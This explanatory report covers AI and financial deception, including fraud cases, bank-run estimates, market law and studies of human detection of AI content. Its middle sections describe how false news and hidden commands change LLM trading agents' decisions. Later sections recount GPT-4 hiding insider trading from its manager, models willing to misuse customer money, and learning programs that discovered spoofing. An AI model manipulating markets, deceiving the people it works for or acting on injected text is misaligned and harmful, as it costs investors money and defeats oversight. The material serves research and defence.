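Unlike a lie to voters, a lie to investors can pay off within minutes, even if it is exposed a few hours later. A correction brings the price back, but it doesn't return the money people lost by trading in between.

Moving a share price also takes fewer people than swinging an election. If a small company's shareholders are offering 20,000 shares at prices spread evenly between £1.00 and £1.10, a single fund can push the price up by 10% by buying them all for about £21,000. The same rise in a very large company's share price could take many millions of pounds, so small companies are easier targets.

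### How the deceiver makes money

The deceiver trades before spreading the lie. Suppose an operator buys shares in a small company and then spreads a false report that a rival will buy the company for £2.00 a share.

| Time | What happens | Share price | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier weeks | The operator buys 100,000 shares | £1.00 | Has paid £100,000 |
| 10:00 | The operator spreads the false report | £1.00 | Holds 100,000 shares |
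| 10:05 | Other traders rush to buy | £1.40 | Begins selling |
| 10:15 | The operator sells the last shares | £1.25 | Has received £130,000, or £1.30 a share on average |
| 10:30 | The company denies the report | £1.00 | Holds nothing and is £30,000 ahead |

The £30,000 profit comes from the buyers, who paid £130,000 for shares that are worth £100,000 again by 10:30. The US Department of Justice calls this kind of fraud a "pump and dump". An operator can also do the reverse by borrowing and selling shares, spreading a false story about fraud at the company, and buying the shares back more cheaply.

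Traders don't have to be convinced. If the shares are worth £2.00 with a takeover and £1.00 without one, a trader who thinks the report has a 40% chance of being true should be willing to pay:

*0.4 × £2.00 + 0.6 × £1.00 = £1.40*

A report that most traders think is probably false could still raise an asset's price by 40%. Some may even buy the asset because of a rumour they are sure is false, since they expect others to believe it.

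Options can make the profit from false information much larger. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and it costs very little if the share is trading well below that price. In the autumn of 2023, the property investor Jonathan Larmore spent more than $775,000 on shares and soon-to-expire options in WeWork, an office-rental company close to bankruptcy. According to WRENews, he then published a press release in which a fake investment firm offered to buy 51% of the shares held by minority shareholders, at a premium of more than 700%.

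Larmore mistimed the press release, which appeared after the market had closed and his options had expired. He made no profit, but a judge still sentenced him to five years in prison, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In a similar case, the activist investor Robert Scott Murray pleaded guilty over a fake offer for Getty Images, whose shares his company had already bought, according to Investment Executive. AI is useful for such schemes but not essential, because they need little more than a believable announcement.

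### False reports that moved the whole market

The best-known false report to move share prices is older than today's AI. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $136 billion, or roughly 1% of its value, within three minutes. It recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House said the report was false. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. Its aims seem to have been political, and nobody has shown that it traded on the fall.

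On 22 May 2023, an image that was probably AI-generated appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. Several accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, and the local fire department soon confirmed that there had been no explosion. The index's companies were worth about $35 trillion at the time, so the fall was:

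*$35 trillion × 0.003 = about $105 billion*

The market had grown so much since 2013 that a roughly similar loss was only about a third as large in percentage terms. Share prices often move by 0.3% in a morning, and traders were also following talks on the American debt ceiling that day. The timing suggests that the image caused much of the fall, but probably not all of it.

A much larger swing came on 7 April 2025, during a sharp fall in share prices over President Trump's tariffs, when a false headline said he was considering pausing them for 90 days. American shares gained more than $2 trillion within minutes, then lost most of it when the White House denied the report. The headline seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview, not from AI or deliberate deception. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries. The false report was plausible and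 concerned the decision traders were waiting for. A dull, well-timed false statement about tariffs or interest rates would probably move the market more than a spectacular fake image.

### The fake bid for Touchstone Exploration

The clearest recent case of someone using a chatbot to try to move a share price involves Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. Between May and November 2024, Christopher Woolcott, from south-east London, bought almost £70,000 of its shares in his own name and those of his wife and son. He had debts and had already lost money on the company, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026).

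Woolcott then wrote to Touchstone as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm he had made up. He used an AOL address and said that malware had disabled his work email. He offered £154 million in cash, about twice what the company was worth. As proof of funds, he forged a letter from HSBC describing an account holding £217 million and a £100 million credit facility. Another letter came from an invented solicitor at a real law firm.

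He later told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance", downloaded logos from Google and improvised the signatures. He printed the documents and posted them from a stationery shop.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought the offer was "too good to be true", and the company had already noticed several warning signs. Baay still agreed to meet the buyer's representative at the May Fair Hotel in London. Woolcott went himself, posing as "Greg Thomas" and speaking with a Boston accent. *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (Colliander, 2026) recounts that Woolcott said his client was skiing in Switzerland and pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined a group of Touchstone investors on the chat service Discord, where he planned to leak the news.

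The bid never reached the market, so the share price did not react. A successful announcement might have doubled the value of his shares, for a gain of around £70,000.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, opened an investigation in March 2025. Investigators traced three phone numbers, supposedly belonging to different people, to one handset, and a parking payment showed that Woolcott's car had been near the shop. Woolcott pleaded guilty in September 2026. On 10 November a judge sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for two years, and 200 hours of unpaid work, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026).

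ChatGPT made it easier to forge a bank letter, which was already the easiest part of this fraud. Woolcott could have copied the layout from the internet, and a phone call to HSBC or the law firm would have exposed even a polished letter. He needed the board to announce the bid, and the board had time and a strong reason to check it. Larmore avoided this obstacle by issuing a press release himself. An AI-written rumour posted directly to investors would also avoid it, but investors would have less reason to believe it.

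### Stories written for clicks

Some people who publish false financial news never trade on it. On 20 May 2026, a man in the Chinese province of Sichuan posted an article of about 3,000 characters that he had generated with a language model. It contained misleading share price predictions and false claims about stamp duty and about a change that would let people sell shares on the day they bought them. Police found that he wanted income from web traffic, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a Xinhua report. The police gave him an administrative penalty, and the article was removed. The report says the article disrupted the market but gives no figure for any change in prices.

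This motive could make false stories more common than the profit sequence alone would suggest. The author did not need shares, accomplices or a view on whether prices would rise or fall. He could also have published many such articles cheaply and earned money from whichever spread.

Fraudsters who want larger sums may have better uses for AI than moving share prices. Someone who can convincingly imitate a chief executive can ask the finance department for money directly, without having to guess how a market will react. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI-generated impersonations of executives and lawyers to target company payments, according to IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* (2026).

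*Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) argues that coordinated market manipulation using AI is "already well underway" and doing real damage. The cases above support this only in part, because they show attempts but no AI-written falsehood that earned its author a trading profit. Successful manipulators are less likely to appear in court, so the problem may be worse than the public record shows.

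### Whether cheap advertising could start a bank run

Banks lend out most of the money their customers deposit, so even a sound bank can run short if enough customers ask for their money back at once. In June 2014, a week after another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed, anonymous messages claimed that First Investment Bank was in trouble. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva, more than $500 million, within hours.

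In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper estimated that £10 of social media advertising for a false, AI-generated story might move as much as £1 million in bank deposits, Cyprus Mail (2025) reported. They used AI to create headlines, websites and posts saying that customers' money was not safe, then showed samples to 500 people in the UK. About 34% said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27% said somewhat likely.

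According to Tech Monitor, the researchers projected from these answers that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw money, which is two thirds of the share who said they were likely to. They multiplied this by the average British account balance:

*405 people × £8,267 = about £3.3 million*

Allowing for people who would share the story raised the estimate to £10.7 million. Roughly 80% said they were likely to share it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

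The advertising price is believable. Fenimore Harper's *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation*, an earlier report on deepfake scams using the prime minister's image, found that up to £21,053 of advertising had reached up to 891,834 people. At that rate, £10 reaches about 424 people. To move £1 million, 121 of them, or 29%, would each have to move an average balance.

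That 29% is the weak part of the estimate. It depends on people doing what they said they would do just after researchers had put an alarming story in front of them. Online, most people scroll past adverts, and many of those who saw this one would bank elsewhere. If only 0.88% of the 424 moved their savings, the same share that started a chat in the Meta test by Chen and colleagues, the total would be:

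*424 × 0.0088 × £8,267 = about £31,000*

This is 3% of the headline figure, and it may still be far too high, since moving a bank account takes more effort than starting a chat. But £31,000 for £10 would be alarming if it held at a larger scale. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it is hard to imagine an ethical field test.

The estimate also assumes that people would move their whole balance. Britain's deposit guarantee covered up to £85,000 per person at each bank when the study came out and now covers up to £120,000, so a customer with £8,267 would get it back even if the bank failed. Some would panic anyway, but they could ask the bank or search for the story first. The sharing figure has a similar weakness, because in experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who had come to believe a false theory were not clearly more willing to post it.

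Large depositors are a bigger danger because the guarantee covers only a small part of their money. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in 24 hours in March 2023, and most of its deposits were above the American insurance limit. That run began after the bank truthfully announced a large loss on its bonds. The false messages in Bulgaria also spread when people already had good reason to worry about banks. An attacker would therefore do best to wait for a bank with real problems and exaggerate them. It would then be very hard to tell how much of the run the falsehood had caused.

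*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (OECD, 2025) classed this scenario as a hazard because no AI-driven bank run had occurred. Revolut, a large online bank, told Reuters that one was unlikely but possible.

Regulators take the risk seriously but have recently emphasised other risks more. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warned that AI-generated disinformation could cause bank runs and flash crashes (very sudden falls in prices). It repeated this concern in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). But in an August 2026 letter to finance ministers, FSB chair Andrew Bailey highlighted cyber risk in particular (FSB, 2026).

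The Bank of England's main concerns about AI in July 2026 included a possible share bubble, cyberattacks and AI companies' debts (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*). The Bank has also been testing whether AI systems might all sell at once during a crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If they did so in response to a false report, the report could do more damage than its credibility would suggest.

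### What market abuse law prohibits

In Britain and the European Union, market abuse rules prohibit spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a share, if the person spreading it knew or ought to have known that it was false or misleading. The rules cover rumours and online posts, even if the person doesn't trade. Regulators can impose fines without proving intent. The main British criminal offence for misleading statements has a stricter test. The speaker must have known that a statement was false or misleading, been reckless about whether it was, or dishonestly concealed important facts.

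American securities law prohibits false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares. To prove fraud under its main rule, prosecutors and regulators generally have to show intent to deceive or, in most civil cases, recklessness. The rule also covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out, so selective truth of a kind that is ordinary in election advertisements can be illegal in a financial market. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule.

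Prosecutors don't always use these laws. Woolcott pleaded guilty to fraud by false representation and three counts of making a false instrument, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*. Neither offence requires a price to move. A jury convicted Larmore of securities fraud and of tender offer fraud, which covers fake bids, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Convicted Of $77 Million Tender Offer Fraud*.

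Proving intent is hard even without AI, because publishing an opinion about a company and then trading its shares is often legal. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, a well-known short seller, of securities fraud. Chapman (2026) reported that he had described what he was doing as "taking candy from a baby". Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said the verdict would frighten other short sellers into silence, according to InvestmentNews' *Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud scheme*. Honest short sellers sometimes expose frauds, so a rule that punished everyone who published criticism and then traded quickly would also protect dishonest companies.

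Using software to manipulate a market makes little difference to the question of intent when someone plainly ordered the manipulation. Investment Executive's *Exec convicted in crypto manipulation scheme* reports that an American jury convicted Shane Hampton, a former executive at a financial technology company, after he and others hired a firm whose trading bot placed orders worth more than $300 million to manipulate a crypto token. A chatbot can leave better evidence than a human accomplice would if the company that runs it keeps the conversations, but an open-weight model on the manipulator's own computer leaves only the records the manipulator saves.

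Liability is harder to prove when the instruction sounds innocent. Suppose a shareholder tells an AI agent to build interest in a small company, and the agent invents a contract with a major customer and posts about it from 50 accounts. The shareholder sells at a profit and says he never asked for a lie. A British regulator could argue that he ought to have known, since language models told to persuade people often make false claims. A criminal court would need proof that he actually knew or was reckless, and a short, vague instruction is little evidence of either.

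Investigators could still start from the sale of the shares. The FCA used records of share transactions in tracing Woolcott, and no comparable record exists for a person who deceives voters. But an operator working with AI has fewer accomplices who might inform on them. In an Australian case referred by ASIC, the country's markets regulator, the offenders had used Telegram chats in a plan to push up share prices, and the judge said the crime lay essentially in their agreement. A person who replaces the other members of such a group with AI accounts has no one to conspire with, so prosecutors would have to bring a different charge and prove it without messages between accomplices.

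## False information aimed at trading software

A false report can move a share price without deceiving any investor if trading software acts on it first. Older programs could already react to headlines, but language models can act on almost any text, and ordinary investors can now use them.

A language-model trading agent works in a repeating cycle. Software collects a share's recent prices, statistics calculated from them, the account's cash and holdings, and a batch of news and social media posts. From this, the model produces a decision to buy, sell or hold and a number of shares, often with the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The software then sends the order to a broker.

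American brokerages started accepting such agents in 2026. In May, Robinhood, which is popular with small investors, began letting customers connect agents of their choice. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to Robinhood (2026). Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services. On 29 September, Robinhood launched a built-in agent for millions of customers, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

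### False news and hidden commands

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily a stranger could change what an AI trading agent does. The test covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, using past prices and no real money. The attacker could post in public but knew nothing about the agent and had no access to it. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and was told to follow price trends.

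The researchers recorded the agent's decision on each stock, then added one piece of hostile text to what it read and ran it again. They measured:

*attack success rate = runs in which the decision changed ÷ all runs*

A decision counted as changed if the agent chose a different action or a different number of shares. In 150 repeat runs without hostile text, the decision never changed, so chance can't explain the results. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent switched between buying, selling and holding.

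The researchers compared two kinds of attack. Prompt injection hides a command in text the agent reads, such as one to override its trading rules. Information injection places false but ordinary-looking information where the agent will read it as evidence.

| Content of the added text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| False news of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
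| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| All information injection | 61.7% |
| All hidden commands | 13.8% |

Hidden commands mostly failed because they conflicted with the agent's instructions, which the model usually followed. False news doesn't conflict with them, since the instructions tell the agent to act on news. It also contains no suspicious commands for security software to detect. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between hidden commands and false news, because one of the four types of command was meant to misuse the agent's tools and this agent had none. Without that type, hidden commands succeeded 16.2% of the time.

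In a further 990 runs with 22 types of invented event, about 55% of decisions changed, and 87% of those changed to the action the attacker wanted. In most of the other changed decisions, the agent cancelled a planned purchase but did not go on to sell. Invented regulatory and legal events worked 67% of the time, compared with 26% for general talk about a company's prospects.

### Signs of credibility and the agent's position

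Two false reports about senior executives, each about 30 words long, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Removing either the source or the signs of urgency from one report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Marking a claim as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60 to 80%. The wording tests were small, with five repetitions on a single stock for each report, but they suggest that the model's decisions depended largely on the style of the news. Real breaking news has the same style, so a filter that blocked that style would also block true reports.

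The agent did check which company a report was about. A false report naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

Success also depended on whether the agent would otherwise have held or bought the stock. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy, probably because the real indicators already supported buying. False news of a specific event changed 69% of decisions to hold and 100% of decisions to buy. The agent would have bought only five of the stocks, so other differences between companies may explain part of this pattern. Across all the false information, the success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

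When the agent already owned a stock, the attacks changed nothing. This doesn't mean it was safe, because it was going to sell anyway.

### Which defences helped

More capable models resisted some attacks but not others. On five of the strongest attacks, the average success rate fell from 65% against GPT-4o-mini to 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-4o was never fooled by invented indicators or by sources that seemed to agree, which it could compare with the real price data. It had nothing to compare false news with, and false news still fooled it 93% of the time. False news fooled GPT-5 43% of the time, but GPT-5 was more easily misled than GPT-4o by invented indicators.

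Labelling the false text could also make a model look safer than it was. In most tests, the researchers labelled the text as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the false text every time. When they put the same text among ordinary headlines without the label, Claude changed 46% of its decisions, and three other models changed 60 to 72% of theirs. All these models are older than the ones Robinhood offers, so the figures may not apply to its agents.

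Mixing a false report in with as many as 240 other headlines made no difference, though these were general market headlines and none contradicted the report. Setting the agent to trade cautiously lowered the attack's average success rate from 70% to 28%, but gave little protection when the agent was about to buy.

The researchers also split the work among several agents, with very different results depending on the arrangement.

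| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to a coordinator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

The debate failed because the analysts persuaded each other into an apparent consensus. The coordinator instead compared the false claim with separate assessments of the company and its share price, and gave the trader a more cautious summary. The claim still reached at least one agent in every run, so the coordinator helped by making the trader less likely to act on it. Using a coordinator also takes longer, which is a drawback when true news quickly loses its value.

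Wang and Saxena also recommend two defences they did not test. An agent could wait for an independent source to confirm a report, or its software could limit how much it trades on a single unconfirmed report.

### A subtler attack

*AutoRedTrader* found a much lower success rate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real news about Bitcoin, such as altering a figure or the reason for a price movement, and tested the altered news on a trading agent using 60 days of data from 2023. The attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%), even though false items made up 69% of the news it retrieved. When the agent also received a summary of past prices, the attack changed 11 decisions (18.33%), but the drop could easily be due to chance.

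The two studies tested different things. A small distortion gives an agent less reason to trade than a report of a sudden crisis, and Bitcoin has no chief executive whose resignation could be falsely reported. *AutoRedTrader* also gave its attacker more power in one respect, by adding instructions to the agent that encouraged habits such as overconfidence, which a stranger posting online couldn't do. Without those instructions, the attack changed 14 decisions.

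The altered news did little financial damage. The agent earned 22.27% over the period, compared with 23.50% without the attack.

### What one post could move

To estimate the effect on a market, Wang and Saxena gave their agent $10,000 and let it borrow another $10,000. A false report that made it buy led it to commit about $16,000. If 10,000 such agents read the same post and all of them acted on it, they would place orders worth:

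*10,000 × $16,000 = $160 million*

At the average success rate of 61.7%, the total would be:

*$160 million × 0.617 = about $99 million*

At *AutoRedTrader*'s rate, it would be about $43 million.

The effect would depend on how heavily the company's shares are traded. Roughly $10 billion of Apple shares change hands on an ordinary day, so $99 million would be about 1% of a day's trading. For a small company with $2 million of daily trading, it would be about 50 days' worth. The agents could not find that many shares to buy, and the price would jump long before they had spent the money.

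These totals are closer to an upper limit than a forecast because they assume that every agent has $20,000 to spend, follows the same company and trades without asking its owner. Robinhood's built-in agents ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns this setting off, and can use only the money in a separate account, according to 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股？*. Customers can also cap the size of each trade. Ten thousand agents would be about 7% of the accounts Robinhood reported in September, and few of those agents are likely to follow the same small company.

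The success rate also includes sales and cancelled purchases, which would not add to a wave of buying. The $99 million is an average over many posts and stocks. Agents that use the same model and instructions tend to react alike, so any one post would probably influence nearly all of them or very few.

The person who wrote the post would still need a way to profit. Wang and Saxena estimate very roughly that trading ahead of the agents could earn about $10 per agent, or $100,000 from 10,000 agents. Such trading requires money and a brokerage account, and it leaves records for investigators.

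### Markets full of similar agents

A price can recover from a false report if other traders see the mistake and trade against it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when most of those traders are also AI agents. They simulated a market in one share and set its true value at $100, then $120, then $90. Some traders were language models that received an estimate of this value, and the rest bought and sold at random. The researchers measured the average gap between the share's price and its true value.

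With accurate information, the agents made the market work better. They bought the share when it was too cheap and sold it when it was too expensive, and the gap between its price and its value shrank steadily as they replaced the random traders.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. This time, the gap grew as the agents' share of the market rose. When all the traders were AI agents, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

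The reason is simple arithmetic. When the true value rose to $120, the agents should have bought. But if $120 is 25% too high, the share is really worth:

*$120 ÷ 1.25 = $96*

Many agents sold because this was less than the old price of $100. With neutral comments, all of the agents' orders had pushed the price towards its true value. With misleading comments, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comments also included instructions on how to trade, so this test falls between false news and a hidden command.

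In a separate experiment, seven models made trading decisions in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. More capable models resembled each other more closely, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had built them. This matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a large group, while shared ones do not:

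*variance of the group's average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²*

Here σ² measures how widely one model's leftover decisions vary, ρ is the correlation between models, and N is the number of models. In the experiment, σ² was about 0.021 and ρ was about 0.48. Ten independent models would reduce the variance to 0.002, but ten models this similar would reduce it only to 0.011, and adding more of them could never bring it below 0.010.

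The evidence that better models create more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 21 comparisons all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent. The misinformation test used only three models. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded in the wrong direction most often, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

### Missing safeguards and simulated crashes

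A trading agent's design can limit the damage when its model is fooled, but published designs rarely include the necessary safeguards. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic trading systems. None of the papers described a system that both recorded where news came from and checked it against a second source, or a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven teams had released their code, and none of it enforced limits on losses or holdings independently of the model. These were research prototypes that couldn't send orders to a broker, so commercial products may be better protected.

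The researchers then tested how three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reacted to an unsourced report that a company was under investigation. Each managed 300 shares. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, usually the whole holding.

Models sometimes recognised old hoaxes. When Gemini read the false Associated Press post from 2013, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the post a hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini seems to have remembered the incident, which would not help it with a new falsehood. Luna almost always kept its shares after this post and after a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

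The researchers put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market for a share worth $100. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The table shows how often one false headline caused a crash among agents based on DeepSeek.

| Number of agents | Runs that ended in a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

Such a small number of agents could cause a crash because each sold everything at once, all of them acted within four minutes, and the simulated share was thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

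The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. It compares the price with a recent average, and the price fell slowly enough for the average to fall with it. An automatic halt outside the language model reduced the deepest fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Automatic selling after a 3% loss made matters worse, because each round of sales pushed other agents past the same limit.

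Small changes to the simulation had large effects. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs rather than every run, while 600 still caused one in 97%. When the researchers doubled the buying by traders who look for underpriced shares, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes.

Both simulated markets also have only one share and no company that can deny a false report, and rival traders can't learn to spot the agents' mistakes and profit from them. These omissions probably make crashes too easy to produce, but other omissions could hide risks, such as losses in one share forcing investors to sell other shares. The simulations are therefore useful for comparing safeguards, but they can't show how many agents it would take to move a real price.

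### Deception through orders

Traders can also mislead software through the orders they place. Most exchanges show the orders waiting at each price, and many trading programs use this list to predict where the price will go. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand.

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the best offer to sell is $10.02. A spoofer who wants 1,000 shares offers to buy them at $10.00, then offers to sell 50,000 at $10.03. Other programs treat the large order as a sign that the price is about to fall, and some sell to the spoofer at $10.00. The spoofer then cancels the large order. Anyone could have accepted it until then, so it was deceptive only in what it implied about the spoofer's intentions.

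Trading programs that learn from waiting orders are vulnerable to spoofing. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman showed that a spoofer could move prices in a simulated market where some traders learned from these orders. Those traders usually still did better by using the orders than by ignoring them, so the market remained open to manipulation.

A program can also discover spoofing by itself. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd trained a trading program by trial and error in a simulated market, rewarding it only for profit. The program learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Byrd then used a second program to recognise spoofing and changed the rewards to discourage it. The trading program stopped spoofing and still made money, but less than before.

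Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas reached a similar conclusion in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023). They worked out the conditions under which a program that continually offers to buy and sell would learn to manipulate other traders, and found those conditions in data from the Nasdaq exchange. They also found that two such programs could learn to coordinate. The study shows that real markets offer an incentive to manipulate, but it does not show that any program trading in them has learned to do so.

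Intent is harder to establish when a program learns to spoof on its own. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, chose the tactic himself, but a firm that rewards a program only for profit may end up spoofing without having chosen to. After this research, though, such a firm can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen this. Honest firms also cancel many orders as prices change, so a high cancellation rate doesn't prove spoofing.

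Language-model agents are less obvious targets for spoofing because many are slow. In Wang and Saxena's tests, TradingAgents, a widely used academic system, took more than four minutes to reach a decision, and a spoofer could have cancelled their order by then. False posts are a better way to manipulate these agents. The agents respond with orders meant to be filled, so a search for spoofing would miss the manipulation.

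### The 2023 insider-trading experiment

An agent can also deceive the person it trades for. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment with a fictional stock portfolio and an insider tip. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described it in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*.

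The model was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Its own search for good trades had failed, and the tip concerned an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading. It used the tip in roughly three quarters of runs, and in about 90% of those, its report to the manager concealed the real reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly, it usually kept lying.

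The researchers designed the situation to encourage GPT-4 to lie, but nobody told it to. It misbehaved less often under less pressure. An explicit warning against insider trading also reduced the misbehavior but did not eliminate it.

In 2025, another Apollo Research team found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would also hide insider trading in this scenario. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), economists at the Bank of Italy asked models to play the head of a financial company that could pay its debts with customers' money. They reported that some models were much more willing to do so than others. GPT-4's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often the models now trading for customers would lie. They are still a reason to check an agent's orders and the news it read rather than rely on its own account of why it traded.

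## Why people fail to notice

The Apollo researchers could see that GPT-4 was hiding its insider trading because they could read its reasoning, but a voter or an investor usually sees only the finished message. Several features of AI-generated messages and conversations make deception hard to notice. People sometimes sense that something is wrong, however, and their suspicion can protect them.

### Telling AI output from the real thing

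When half the items in a test are real and half are AI-made, someone who guesses will get about 50% right. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and extracted 34 accuracy figures. Only eight were clearly above 50%. Text was the hardest to judge, with 2 of 24 results clearly better than guessing, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices.

These counts probably somewhat understate how well people can spot AI text. Twelve of the studies had 21 participants or fewer, and Ramos based the margins of error on the number of participants rather than the larger number of judgments they made, so a modest ability would often not have shown up.

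People are better at spotting chatbots when they have a reason to be suspicious. In a small study by Kober and colleagues that Ramos includes, participants who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned. Targets of fake accounts are seldom warned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants in another study mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

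Larger experiments have tested voices, faces and video. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall of 2024. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five image generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent video clips of everyday scenes. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people video clips of nature, history and film.

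| Material | Judged correctly | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 61% | Barrington and colleagues |
| Real voices | 67% | Barrington and colleagues |
| Real faces mixed with StyleGAN2 faces (2020) | 56–58% | Guo and colleagues |
| Real faces mixed with Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces (2024) | 88–89% | Guo and colleagues |
| Real faces mixed with GPT-5 faces (2025) | 75–82% | Guo and colleagues |
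| Real videos mixed with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney videos | 62.5% | Xue and colleagues |
| Videos that Veo 3 made from a written description | 43% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Videos that animated a still image | 79% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Real videos in the same test | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |

Older image generators sometimes produced more convincing fakes than newer ones. Faces from GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion often looked too polished, which untrained people noticed, while the mistakes made by the older StyleGAN2 were small and local. Someone who needs a profile picture for a fake account might therefore do better with StyleGAN2.

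Impersonation depends more on whether a clone sounds like a particular person. Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group, who did not know AI was involved, whether two recordings came from the same speaker. These listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time but rarely confused two real people with similar voices. They were strangers to the speakers, though, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests a close friend or partner might be harder to fool.

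It is unclear how well this familiarity protects politicians. Barrington and colleagues cite work by Groh and colleagues in which people distinguished real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. But *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes another study in which people did only slightly better than chance on political deepfakes, even with warnings or incentives. The quality of the fakes may explain the difference.

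People also overestimate how well they spot AI-generated videos compared with others. Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 62% of the videos right, and almost exactly did, but they ranked themselves about 13 places too high in a line of 100. Those who were more certain about individual videos than their accuracy justified were also more likely to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. People who rated their own AI knowledge highly tended to be more overconfident. These are correlations, but they suggest that feeling knowledgeable about AI does little to protect people from being deceived.

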